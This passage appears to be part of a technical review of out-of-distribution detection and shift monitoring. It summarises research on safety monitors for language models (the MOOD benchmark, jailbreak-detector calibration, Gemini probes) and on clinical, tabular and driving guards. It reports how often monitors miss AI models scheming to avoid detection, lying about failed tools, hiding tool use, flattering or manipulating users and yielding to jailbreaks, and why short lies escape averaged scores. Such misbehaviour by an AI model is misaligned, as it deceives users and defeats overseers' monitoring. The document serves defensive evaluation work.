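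If this condition fails, the false-alarm rate can rise only a little when novel inputs are rare. Even if π̂ were zero, the rate would be at most α/(1 − π). With α at 10%, that is 10.5% when 5% of inputs are novel and 20% when half are. An operator can also avoid the condition by fixing π̂ in advance at the largest share of novel inputs that the guard has to handle, though the guard will then detect somewhat fewer of them.

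Balachandran tested the correction in 1,695 runs in which the old threshold gave at least 12% false alarms and at most 10% of inputs were novel. With the correction, the false-alarm rate averaged 4.2% and did not exceed 7.5% in any run. The median detection rate was 67% of what an ideal threshold set with labels would have achieved. Some of this loss comes from the margins for sampling error, since the guard used less than half of its allowance of false alarms. Without the margin in π̂, the median rose to 71%.

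### A detector that learns from its own decisions

Some detectors use the unlabeled stream to change the score as well as the threshold. One kind keeps a memory bank of inputs it has flagged as novel and gives higher scores to inputs that resemble them. After each batch, it adds the highest-scoring inputs to the bank, always taking the same share of the batch.

If a batch contains no novel inputs, everything it adds is ordinary. Similar ordinary inputs then get higher scores, so the detector is more likely to add them too. Balachandran calls this self-poisoning. Let ρ be the share of the bank that is wrong, and suppose the chance that the next addition is wrong is a + bρ. Here a is the chance of a wrong addition to a clean bank, and b measures how strongly existing mistakes lead to new ones. The bank's composition moves toward that of its additions, so it settles where ρ = a + bρ. When b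 is below 1, this gives

ρ = a/(1 − b),

or 1 if the fraction is larger than 1. If b is 1 or more, the whole bank eventually becomes wrong, however small a is.

Across 4.3 million additions, Balachandran estimated a at 0.048 and b at 0.947, which gives an equilibrium of about 91%. In streams where novel inputs were rare and arrived in bursts, the measured share of wrong entries was indeed above 90%. These estimates combine streams with very different shares of novel inputs, and separate estimates suggest that feedback is not always the main cause:

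| Novel inputs in the stream | a | b | a/(1 − b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 88% |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.77 | 74% |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.90 | 20% |

When only 1% of inputs are novel, the bank fills with mistakes almost entirely because the detector has to add something from every batch. Feedback matters more when 10% are novel, where it raises the share of mistakes in the bank from 17% to 74%.

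In bursty streams with at most 10% novel inputs, these detectors had an AUROC 0.163 lower on average than the same detectors without updates. The loss was 0.114 when Balachandran repeated the experiments with new random seeds. Adding a smaller share of each batch reduced the loss but did not prevent it. The false-alarm rate fell toward zero because the detectors flagged almost nothing, so an operator who watched only for false alarms might have thought the detectors were improving.

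Balachandran's remedy judges each possible addition to the bank against a frozen reserve, a fixed set of ordinary inputs, using the original score. In the main experiments, an input needed a p-value of about 0.006 or less against the reserve to enter the bank. Mistakes already in the bank cannot affect this test, so they cannot lead to more mistakes. In 4,800 runs, mistakes never made up more than 11.1% of the bank. However, the bank was of little use even when it was clean. Its median contribution to the detection rate was zero, and the detector would have caught more novel inputs if it had used its whole allowance of false alarms on the original score.

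The guarantee for this gate assumes that ordinary inputs in deployment are exchangeable with the reserve. The experiments met this assumption by using a reserve of held-out ordinary inputs from the evaluation data, but a hospital with an old reserve cannot assume the same. If its ordinary scans have drifted, more of them will look novel against the reserve and enter the bank. Balachandran proposes the label-free correction in that case, which again requires drift to have a larger effect than novel scans that look ordinary.

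## The view that a detector is worth using without a guarantee

Every guarantee described so far depends on an assumption that an operator often cannot check, so many engineers use a guard without a guarantee. They measure what it catches and repair it when they find mistakes. The two-world theorem does not rule this out, because it limits only what can be guaranteed.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) make this case for language models in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. Developers cannot foresee every way a model might misbehave, and repairing the model is often much harder than monitoring it. The usual monitor is a safety classifier trained on conversations labeled safe or unsafe, but it may miss misbehavior of a kind missing from its training. A novelty detector running beside it may catch some of this, but it will also flag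 harmless oddities. Feng and colleagues say developers can check these and add them to the training data, after which they no longer count as novel. They also think some extra false alarms may be worth accepting to catch a catastrophic failure.

### When a fallible guard pays for itself

Simple accounting supports them up to a point. Let π be the share of conversations that are harmful, d the guard's detection rate and f its false-alarm rate. Let L be the loss that each catch prevents and c the cost of each false alarm. The guard is worth running if

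πdL > (1 − π)fc.

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a detector has a 1% false-alarm rate and a 40% detection rate. Out of a million conversations, it catches 40 of the 100 harmful ones and flags about 10,000 harmless ones. The detector is worth using if preventing one failure justifies checking 250 harmless conversations, as it easily does when the failure could kill people.

A developer can use the inequality without a guarantee, but only with values of d and f that are accurate in deployment. If the detection rate is 0.6% rather than 40%, the developer has to check about 16,700 harmless conversations for each failure caught.

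### Seven failures left out of training

Measuring d for unforeseen failures is hard because developers have already trained commercial safety classifiers on large collections of known failures, and they would soon add any new collection to the next version's training. Feng and colleagues avoid this problem in their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), by training their own classifiers. They leave seven known kinds of failure out of the 85,164 labeled conversations used for training, then test the classifiers on those seven.

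The general text used in the underlying language models' original training probably included similar material. Feng and colleagues argue that models learn which behavior is acceptable mostly in later training, so the test still resembles a real surprise. But commercial classifiers are trained on many more kinds of failure than the one Feng and colleagues tested, so the benchmark's detection rates do not apply directly to them.

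They set each threshold so that it flags 1% of 2,160 safe conversations of a familiar kind, or about 22 of them. They tried several novelty detectors, and two helped most:

- The perplexity detector uses a language model trained on safe conversations and measures how badly, on average, it predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) in a new one.
- The Mahalanobis detector fits a normal distribution to the classifier's internal activations on safe training conversations. It then measures how far a new conversation's activations lie from the center, counting a given distance as larger in directions where the training activations vary little.

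To combine a novelty score with the safety classifier's score, they use

combined score = safety score + λ × novelty score,

where λ is the largest weight that does not lower the detection rate on familiar unsafe conversations. The seven held-out failures play no part in choosing it. With classifiers built on Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google, the detection rates were as follows:

| Kind of conversation | Classifier alone | With Mahalanobis | With both detectors |
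|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery or agreement | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming to avoid detection | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Hiding the use of a software tool | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Lying about a missing or failed tool | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
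| Writing insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |

Feng and colleagues report that the two detectors together raised the average, which includes the familiar unsafe conversations, from 38.8% to 45.7%. Over the seven held-out failures alone, the average rose from 31.3% to 39.2%.

Jailbreak detection rose by nearly 24 percentage points, but detection of three kinds of failure stayed close to zero. The safety classifier caught none of the 1,998 conversations with insecure code, so it must have scored them all as safer than the riskiest 1% of ordinary safe conversations. Random scores would have caught about 20 of them.

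Perplexity misses these failures for a different reason than the Mahalanobis detector does. It is an average, and a lie about a tool may take up only a few words. If 20 tokens in a conversation of 1,000 are ten times as surprising as the rest, the average rises by only 18%. This may also be why adding perplexity to the Mahalanobis detector lowered the detection rate for hidden tool use from 8.5% to 2.2%. The two scores share one threshold, so a score that barely changes during a failure can dilute one that changes more.

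The Mahalanobis detector depends on the classifier's activations, which for familiar conversations lie mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe. Feng and colleagues found that, in a larger model, the detector helped most with failures whose activations lay far from this line. It helped less with flattering and controlling conversations, whose activations lay near the line. They suggest that the model's representations can lose distinctions that did not matter in its training, much as a network trained on cats and trucks merged cats with dogs.

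### Whether other remedies do better

A developer could put the same effort into a better safety classifier instead. Feng and colleagues compared several ways of doing this and found that a 1.5-billion-parameter classifier with the best combination of detectors did at least as well as one about 20 times larger without detectors. An ensemble of five classifiers did slightly worse than a single one (37.1% on average) because the five classifiers' scores were highly correlated.

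They also tested whether broader training data would be enough. For each kind of failure, they trained a classifier on the other six. Some of those six resemble the seventh, so some improvement was to be expected. To allow for this, they also trained separate classifiers on one additional kind each and counted every conversation that at least one of them caught. If variety itself helps, the classifier trained on all six should beat this pooled result. It clearly did for hidden tool use and scheming, but the two results were similar for most other failures. More varied training therefore helped detect some kinds of failure that were absent from the training data, but a developer could not rely on it to detect a new kind.

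### Harmless conversations in a new language

To measure false alarms, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili. All the thresholds still gave a 1% false alarm rate on familiar conversations.

| Monitor | Average detection rate | False alarms in Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With a language model's rating of its own certainty | 41.2% | 1.1% |
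| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With both perplexity and Mahalanobis | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| With Mahalanobis, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

The monitors with the highest detection rates would be unusable for Swahili speakers. But the failure is easy to notice, and fixing it took few examples. After Feng and colleagues added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's training data, false alarms fell from 98.4% to 7.6% and the average detection rate did not change.

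Suppose harmless Swahili conversations are as common as failures of the seven held-out kinds. Before the repair, the Mahalanobis detector adds about 14 false alarms for each extra failure it catches, and after the repair it adds about one.

This is the best evidence for the practitioners' claim that false alarms can be trained away, though the repaired rate is still more than seven times the target. The benchmark has no set of harmful Swahili conversations, so the experiment does not show whether the repaired detector would still flag them. The repair works only for false alarms, because a missed lie about a tool produces no alarm for anyone to check.

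### Thresholds set on curated prompts

The researchers chose Swahili as an extreme shift. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied a more ordinary one, from prompts curated by researchers to prompts typed by real users. They tested four detectors that look for jailbreaks in a language model's internal signals, and a fifth that uses only perplexity, running each on four language models against twelve families of published attacks.

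One of the detectors, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of 800 harmless and 800 malicious stored prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues set its threshold to give 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On real users' harmless prompts, the false-alarm rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. The researchers calculated that chance variation in a calibration set that small would rarely push the rate above about 9%. On a second collection of real users' prompts, the false-alarm rate exceeded 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and language model.

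The false alarms arose partly because 300 of MTK's stored harmless prompts came from Dolly, as did the calibration prompts. The calibration prompts were new to the detector, but they resembled its stored examples more than real users' prompts did. They therefore got low scores, which made the threshold too low for prompts from other sources. An equally small calibration set of real users' prompts gave fewer false alarms, so the set's size was not the cause.

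When Tehabsim and colleagues recalibrated MTK on real users' prompts, the false-alarm rate returned to between 3.2% and 5.4%. But on Meta's language model Llama-2, the average detection rate across the twelve attack families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. The old threshold had caught almost all the attacks partly because it also flagged nearly a quarter of the harmless prompts.

There were also very large gaps behind the averages. On another Meta model, Llama-3, the recalibrated detector caught 0.2% of one attack family, although its AUROC for that family was 0.918. These figures are compatible. Suppose every attack in a family gets the same score, and 8% of harmless prompts score higher. The AUROC is then 0.92, because a random attack outscores a random harmless prompt 92% of the time. But a threshold that allows only 5% false alarms is above the attacks' score, so the detector catches none of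 them.

In such cases a small change in the threshold can greatly change the detection rate. For the same attack family on Llama-2, raising the false-alarm rate from 5.4% to 7.6% raised the detection rate from 11.4% to 100%. An operator would gladly accept this trade, but would need examples of the attack to know that 7.6% is the right false-alarm rate.

Limiting false alarms to 1% widened the gaps. At that limit, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average on any model. MTK on Llama-3 had the highest average AUROC, 0.962, but caught only 17.4%.

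### Repairing one weakness and creating another

Practitioners can also learn from the misses they find. Tehabsim and colleagues tested this by replacing 200 of MTK's 800 stored malicious prompts with examples resembling the attack family it had missed. They built these examples from requests outside the test set, then recalibrated the threshold to 5%. They averaged the results over three sets of stored prompts.

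| Language model | Missed family, before and after | Other eleven families, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% → 70.6% | 61.0% → 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% → 100% | 78.5% → 72.7% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% → 100% | 56.3% → 49.2% |
| Mistral | 43.8% → 32.4% | 47.2% → 9.5% |

The repair worked on three of the four models, though it made the detector modestly worse at detecting other attacks. On Mistral, it made the detector worse at everything, including detecting the family of attacks that the new examples resembled.

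As a control, Tehabsim and colleagues replaced the same 200 prompts with ordinary malicious ones. On Mistral, this lowered the average for the other families only to 41.7%, so most of the drop after the repair came from the content of the new examples. On Llama-2, the control lowered that average to 55.5%, slightly more than the repair did, so the repair may not have caused the small loss there.

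MTK uses stored examples more directly than most detectors do, so others may react less strongly. But the experiment shows that developers need to retest a guard against every known kind of failure after each repair, not only the kind they meant to fix. They cannot test for failures that nobody has found yet.

### What moving the threshold cannot repair

Recalibration changes how many inputs a guard passes, but not how the score ranks them. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures how much a poor ranking hurts performance. It compares a classifier that abstains when its confidence is low with an ideal one that makes the same predictions but always abstains on its wrong answers first.

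Let a be the classifier's accuracy when it answers everything, and c the share of inputs it answers. The ideal accuracy on the answered inputs is

1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a.

The selective-classification gap is the difference between this ideal and the accuracy the classifier achieves. Suppose the hospital's classifier is right on 90% of scans, and the guard passes 90% of them. An ideal guard would hold back exactly the misread scans, so accuracy on the rest would be 100%. If the real accuracy on the passed scans is 94%, the gap is 6 percentage points. Misread scans that pass the guard then make up 5.4% of all scans, so abstention has removed less than half of the original 10%.

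Rabanser and Papernot divide the gap into five parts, most of which have their own remedy:

- Some inputs are ambiguous, so even the best possible classifier would sometimes be wrong. Repeated or cleaner labels can reduce this part.
- The classifier may be too simple to learn the right rule. A larger model can help.
- The confidence score may put wrong answers ahead of right ones. This requires a better score, for example one that uses more of the network's features or combines several models.
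- A small validation set gives imprecise estimates. More data helps, with an error that shrinks like 1/√n.
- The remainder comes from imperfect training and from distribution shift.

Engineers often adjust a classifier's confidence so that, for instance, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Rabanser and Papernot show that this does little to improve abstention if the adjustment preserves the order of the scores. The hospital could make its confidence figures more accurate and still accept nearly the same misread scans.

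In their experiments, distribution shift caused a separate loss that required training methods designed to withstand it. Their theorem bounds the other four parts of the gap for test inputs drawn from a single fixed distribution. They list shift separately and suggest reweighting the training data or adapting the model to the new setting, both of which require some knowledge of that setting. The hospital therefore cannot determine how much a future shift will widen the gap by measuring it on past scans.

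### From short prompts to long ones

Engineers are in a better position when they know which shift to expect. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Having a second language model check every prompt might double the cost of running the system. Google DeepMind instead used probes, small classifiers that take as input the activations the main model has already computed.

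Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, which users also send. Training on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much, so the engineers looked for a probe design that would work on long prompts when trained only on short ones.

The simplest probe gives each token a score and averages the scores:

score = (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ,

where n is the number of tokens, xⱼ holds the activations for token j, and w holds the learned weights. Suppose a harmful passage of 50 tokens scores 10 per token and everything else scores 0. In a prompt of 500 tokens the average is 1. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens it is 0.005, although the passage is exactly the same. A more elaborate design, which weights tokens by a learned measure of importance, raised too many false alarms on long prompts.

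The new design, MultiMax, replaces the average with a maximum. It scores every token in several different ways, takes the highest score for each way and adds these up:

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ).

Here yⱼ is a processed version of the activations, and each vₕ is one set of learned weights. Harmless text around a harmful passage can no longer dilute that passage's score. Kramár and colleagues eventually selected a variant of the probe that averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average.

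Their tests were stricter than most tests that report an AUROC. They chose each threshold on short prompts only, then tested it on long prompts, conversations with several turns, known jailbreaks and automated attacks, so the results measure how well a fixed threshold holds up under these shifts. The selection criterion was a weighted sum of false alarms and misses, with the most weight on false alarms on ordinary traffic.

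By this measure, the best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro prompted to classify the same inputs, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. The new designs fixed the problem with length, but good performance across the other shifts also required more varied training data. The problems with multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks were only partly solved, and the improvements did little against attackers who adapt to the guard.

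Past data was also somewhat useful for choosing a probe for new conditions. Kramár and colleagues trained many probes that differed only in their random starting points. Those that did best on the validation data also tended to do better on the shifted test data, though the two sets shared no prompts. This is evidence against the strongest form of the regress argument, that past performance gives no information about performance under shift.

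They obtained still lower error rates by combining a probe with a language model in a cascade. The cascade passes prompts whose probe score is below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper threshold and sends the rest to the language model. When it sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, it made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide.

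The cascade consults the language model only when a prompt's score is doubtful, meaning it falls between two thresholds. If a new kind of harmful prompt gets a very low score, the cascade passes it, even if the language model would easily have recognized it. Both thresholds come from past data, so a shift can also move prompts out of the band between them.

These findings informed the probes Google has since deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. This is the practitioners' approach at its most successful. The engineers had no guarantee, but they knew to expect long prompts, understood why the old probes failed on them, and could measure whether the new ones did better.

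### A guard against glare and dust

Glare, fog and dust are equally foreseeable for a car that depends on cameras. Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system, perceives the road with cameras alone. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added what the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) calls a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver, who is the fallback. NHTSA is investigating whether this system can detect glare, fog and dust.

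On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded its investigation to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the detector missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes of this kind, and in each the driving system also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. In these further crashes, the detector failed when it was most needed, because the driving system was failing too.

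Tesla did try to learn from its detector's failures. It began developing an update on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA is concerned that both the original and updated detectors miss poor visibility. The agency also thinks that gaps in Tesla's data and labeling may have led to under-reporting of crashes, and a developer cannot use unrecorded failures to improve a detector.

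Tesla also said in April 2025 that a new way of processing camera signals eliminates the performance loss caused by glare, a statement NHTSA noted in the document that closed the first phase of the investigation. In March 2026 the agency still did not know which vehicles had the updated system.

In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for information that would show how it had calibrated the detector, including its thresholds, its counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses, and the number of examples with fog, glare or dust in its training and test data. It also asked what Tesla had changed to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking, whether those changes had affected the number of misses, and about a 2024 update that turned the warning from red to yellow and removed its chime. Even a detector that works perfectly fails as a guard if the driver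 does not notice its warning, and the agency suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system.

Tesla's answer on the thresholds was due on August 12. In its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA gave the company until September 23 to answer eight of the 24 requests, including the one about reducing false detections. The agency must conduct an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. No recall or final finding from this investigation had appeared by early December 2026.

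The detector's calibration is not public, so the crashes do not show that a shift in the data made its threshold wrong. The threshold may have been wrong from the start, or the score may respond too weakly to glare and dust for any threshold to work. Crash reports also leave out the drives on which the detector warned the driver in time, so they cannot give its detection rate. The counts that the agency requested in July could provide an estimate if Tesla's test data resemble data from the roads where people use the system.

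## Whether a harmful shift can be detected without labels

A hospital can compare April's scans with its calibration set and treat a clear difference as an alarm. This comparison requires no diagnoses, but it can detect only differences in what the hospital records about each scan. Whether the classifier has begun to make more mistakes also depends on the correct diagnoses, and researchers disagree about how much can be inferred about those mistakes from the scans alone.

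### Why a batch reveals more than a single scan

Suppose, as before, that ordinary scans have standard normal scores and the guard flags any score above 2.326. A new scanner then raises every score by 0.3. Hardly any single scan looks unusual, and the guard flags about 21 scans in 1,000 instead of 10. But the average score of 1,000 scans normally varies by only about 0.03, so a rise of 0.3 is easy to detect within a day.

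A batch can also reveal novel inputs whose scores are unremarkable one at a time. Suppose 50 of the day's 1,000 scans show a new disease, and all 50 score between 0.5 and 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 would catch them individually, but it would also flag 31% of ordinary scans. In the batch, however, about 82 scans now score in that range, compared with about 34, give or take 6, on a normal day. If the disease leaves the whole distribution of scores unchanged, as in the earlier example of a silent failure, no batch is large enough to reveal it.

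The hospital also has to decide when to test for a shift. If it tests each day's scans separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in a 30-day month, assuming the days are independent. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) point out that nobody knows in advance how much data it will take to detect a shift, and that correcting for repeated tests makes the tests less sensitive.

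### Betting against the calibration set

A conformal test martingale lets the hospital check for a shift after every scan while limiting the probability of ever raising a false alarm. *WATCH* explains the method as a betting game. For each new scan, the hospital computes a p-value by comparing the scan's score with all earlier scores, then adds the scan to the comparison set. If the scans are exchangeable and the hospital breaks ties at random, the p-values are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

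An imaginary bettor starts with $1 and bets on each p-value before it arrives. A bet is a function h that is never negative and averages 1 between 0 and 1. When the p-value turns out to be p, the bettor's money changes by a factor of h(p). *WATCH* uses

h(p) = 1 + ε(p − 0.5), with ε = −1, 0 or 1.

Choosing ε = −1 means betting on low p-values, and therefore on high scores. The factor is then 1.5 − p. Six scans might go as follows:

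| Scan | p-value | Factor | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.40 | $1.40 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 1.20 | $1.68 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1.45 | $2.44 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.90 | $2.19 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 1.42 | $3.11 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 1.48 | $4.61 |

A novelty detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would accept all six scans, because none has a p-value of 0.01 or less, yet the bettor's money has more than quadrupled.

If the scans are exchangeable, the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α dollars is at most α, by Ville's inequality. If many bettors each start with $1 and stop playing once they have 1/α dollars, their average holding stays at $1 because the game is fair. Those who have stopped hold at least 1/α dollars each and nobody holds less than zero, so at most a share α of them can have stopped. For α = 1%, the hospital raises the alarm at $100. If the money kept growing at the rate in the table, it would reach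 $100 at the nineteenth scan.

The limit on false alarms holds for any betting strategy, but the chance of detecting a shift depends on the strategy. A bettor who always chooses ε = −1 typically loses about 4% of the money on each ordinary scan. After 100 ordinary scans about one cent is left, and the bettor must win back the loss before a shift can set off the alarm. The bettor in *WATCH* therefore spreads the money over the three bets and keeps moving some of it between them. Another version adds up the winnings of bettors who start at every scan. It reacts somewhat faster, but it guarantees only that the average wait for a false alarm is at least a chosen number of scans, which was 20,000 in the experiments.

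The bets also have to match the way the shift changes the p-values. The 50 scans that score between 0.5 and 0.6 lower the average p-value only from 0.50 to 0.49, so a bettor who can bet only on low or high p-values gains almost nothing from them. A lasting shift becomes harder to detect as the new scans fill the comparison set. The staff can conclude from an alarm only that the scans are no longer exchangeable. By the two-world argument, they may not be able to tell from the scores whether ordinary scans have drifted or outliers have arrived.

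### Leaving out expected changes

If the hospital knows how its mix of infants and adults has changed, it can reweight the earlier scans, as before, when it computes the p-values. *WATCH* proves that the weighted p-values are again independent and uniform if the weights are exactly right and no scan depends on the order of the scans before it, though it may depend on which scans they were. The bettor then cannot expect to profit from the change in ages, but may still profit from a change that the weights leave out.

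In practice, *WATCH* learns the weights from the incoming data once a separate martingale that uses only the inputs detects a change. In an experiment with photographs, an unweighted martingale raised an alarm when slightly brightened images made up less than half of the stream. The weighted martingale adapted and raised no alarm in that case, but it did raise one when 70% of the images were strongly brightened.

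This selectivity depends on labels, because the weighted martingale scores each input by how far the prediction is from the correct answer. With labels, it detected conditional shifts in three datasets after an average of 116 to 190 inputs, while a method that tracks the error rate directly took 537 to 803. But the hospital would need a diagnosis for every scan. If the martingale scored only the inputs, weights learned from the stream could again make a new disease look ordinary.

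### Tests aimed at harm

Without labels, a monitor cannot separate harmful shifts from harmless ones by their size alone. Suppose a hospital's classifier misreads 10% of infants' scans and 2% of adults' scans, and the hospital sees equal numbers of each, so the overall error rate is 6%. A shift to 90% infants would raise the error rate to 9.2%, while an equally large shift to 90% adults would lower it to 2.8%.

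Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, give the general formula:

change in error rate = E[(r − 1) · ℓ].

The average is over the old cases, r is how many times as common a case has become, and ℓ is 1 if the classifier gets the case wrong and 0 otherwise. The formula assumes that every new case had some chance of appearing before the shift. Only misclassified cases contribute to the average, and the monitor cannot identify them without labels.

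To try to detect harmful shift without labels, Amoukou and colleagues train a second model to predict the size of the first model's errors, then track the share of inputs with a high predicted error. In their tests on four tabular datasets, the second model explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors but still identified many of the largest. On familiar data, they could choose thresholds at which fewer than 20% of the flagged inputs had small errors. Under shift, this share almost always stayed below 25%, though it sometimes reached 40%. Their limit on false alarms assumes that inputs with small actual errors but high predicted errors do not become more common in deployment. The hospital cannot check this without diagnoses, so the error predictor, like the novelty detector, needs an assumption about new data.

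*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, by Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, tests instead how firmly the training data settle the answers for a new batch. Their test, the Detectron, adapts the idea behind Rejectron:

1. Train a new classifier to give the correct answers on the training data and to contradict the deployed classifier on the new batch. As in Rejectron, the training answers take priority.
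2. Set aside the new inputs on which the two classifiers disagree, and train another classifier to contradict the deployed one on the rest. Continue until there are five new classifiers or no inputs are left.
3. Compute the share of the batch on which at least one new classifier disagreed.
4. Repeat the procedure on 100 batches of held-out familiar inputs, each the same size as the new batch. Raise the alarm if the new batch's share is above the 95th percentile of theirs.

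If the new inputs resemble the old ones, another classifier that does well on the old ones can disagree with the deployed classifier on only a few of the new ones. If it can disagree on many, the training data do not determine the answers, and the deployed classifier's predictions may be guesses. A second version of the test measures how uncertain the classifiers' combined predictions are. The table gives this version's detection rates at a 5% false-alarm rate, with the best result from seven other tests in parentheses.

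| Change | Batch of 10 | Batch of 20 | Batch of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly collected photographs of the same ten kinds of object | 35% (33%) | 56% (52%) | 92% (74%) |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 97% (42%) | 100% (62%) | 100% (89%) |
| Heart-disease records from other health systems | 45% (15%) | 88% (51%) | 100% (98%) |

Ten slides are enough to detect the change of hospital almost every time, but ten photographs are enough to detect the subtler change only about a third of the time.

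The 5% false-alarm rate holds only if an unchanged batch is exchangeable with the held-out ones. One night's scans from the emergency department might not be, even if the hospital's scans overall have not changed. The rate also does not cover harmless shifts. All three changes in the table lowered the classifier's accuracy, so we cannot tell from the experiments how often the Detectron would raise the alarm after a change that did no damage. Training also has to stop in time, because the new classifiers eventually learn to contradict the deployed one on every input, including familiar ones.

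### A test for tabular foundation models

The Detectron retrains a classifier many times, which is impractical for a tabular foundation model. Developers train such a model once, on millions of artificial tables. The model then takes a new table's labeled and unlabeled rows as a single input and fills in the missing labels without further training. Nguyen and colleagues designed the CALD test for two of these models, TabPFN and TabICL.

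CALD briefly adjusts the model's last layers to give correct answers on a small set of familiar labeled rows, called the anchor, and to contradict the model's original answers on the new batch. If the batch resembles the anchor, these aims conflict, and the model's loss on the anchor, a measure of its error, stays high. If the batch is very different, the model can meet both aims and the loss falls. CALD makes the same adjustment with each of 50 familiar batches and raises an alarm if the new batch gives a lower loss than about 95% of them.

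Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD on 14 shifts, using batches of 128 rows. They counted a shift as harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points, which seven did. Averaging their results over the seven harmful and the seven harmless shifts gives the following alarm rates:

| Monitor | After harmful shifts | After harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD on TabPFN | 77% | 53% |
| CALD on TabICL | 95% | 43% |
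| The classifier's top probability | 95% | 55% |

CALD on TabICL has the best combination of the three, but it still raises the alarm after more than two in five harmless shifts, and monitoring the classifier's confidence does nearly as well. These results are averages, and performance varies widely between datasets. With TabPFN, CALD detected the change of hospital in tissue slides only 19% of the time, and with either model it almost always raised the alarm after a harmless shift in bank data.

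When nothing has changed, CALD's false-alarm rate is at most 5% + 1/51, or about 7%. This limit holds only if the new batch is exchangeable with the 50 familiar ones and the operator fixes every setting in advance. The detection rates in the table do not meet the second condition, because Nguyen and colleagues chose the learning rate separately for each model and dataset, partly using data they knew had shifted. With a single fixed learning rate, false alarms without a shift averaged 6.5%. The average AUROC fell by only 0.005, but TabICL's AUROC on the newly collected photographs fell from 0.996 to 0.769.

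They also tried raising the alarm only if the model's confidence had dropped as well. For TabPFN with the fixed learning rate, this cut alarms after harmless shifts from 50% to 17%, while detection of harmful shifts fell only from 80% to 77%. The extra condition could suppress a true alarm if the model is overconfident, because its confidence could stay high while its answers got worse.

### When the inputs stay the same

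Some shifts other than covariate shift can be detected without labels if further assumptions hold, as *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) argues. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* states, however, that covariate shift is the only kind that can be identified without labels. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) looks for one of the other kinds, label-prior shift. For example, a pneumonia epidemic changes the mix of scans, and a monitor can detect that change, but it has to assume that pneumonia still looks the same in order to interpret the change as a rise in cases.

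If the distribution of inputs does not change, any rule that uses only the inputs raises the alarm as often as before. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate then has a 5% detection rate, however large the batch. Nguyen and colleagues showed this by swapping the meanings of the labels in ten datasets without deliberately changing the inputs. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points, but on nine of the datasets CALD's AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its value without a shift. On the tenth, their sampling had slightly changed the inputs. When they instead changed how often each label occurred, the AUROC was at least 0.92 on seven of the ten datasets. CALD missed the change where the classes had very similar inputs.

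*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a guard can recover from the two kinds of shift. The system it tested sorts requests to a digital assistant by what the user wants, and answers only where calibration data certify at least 90% accuracy. The researchers first raised the share of requests outside the assistant's scope to 30%. With the old threshold, accuracy on the answered requests fell to 75.3%. Reweighting by the exact change in frequencies raised it to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. With estimated weights, it answered 68.7% of requests with 86.7% accuracy, below the target.

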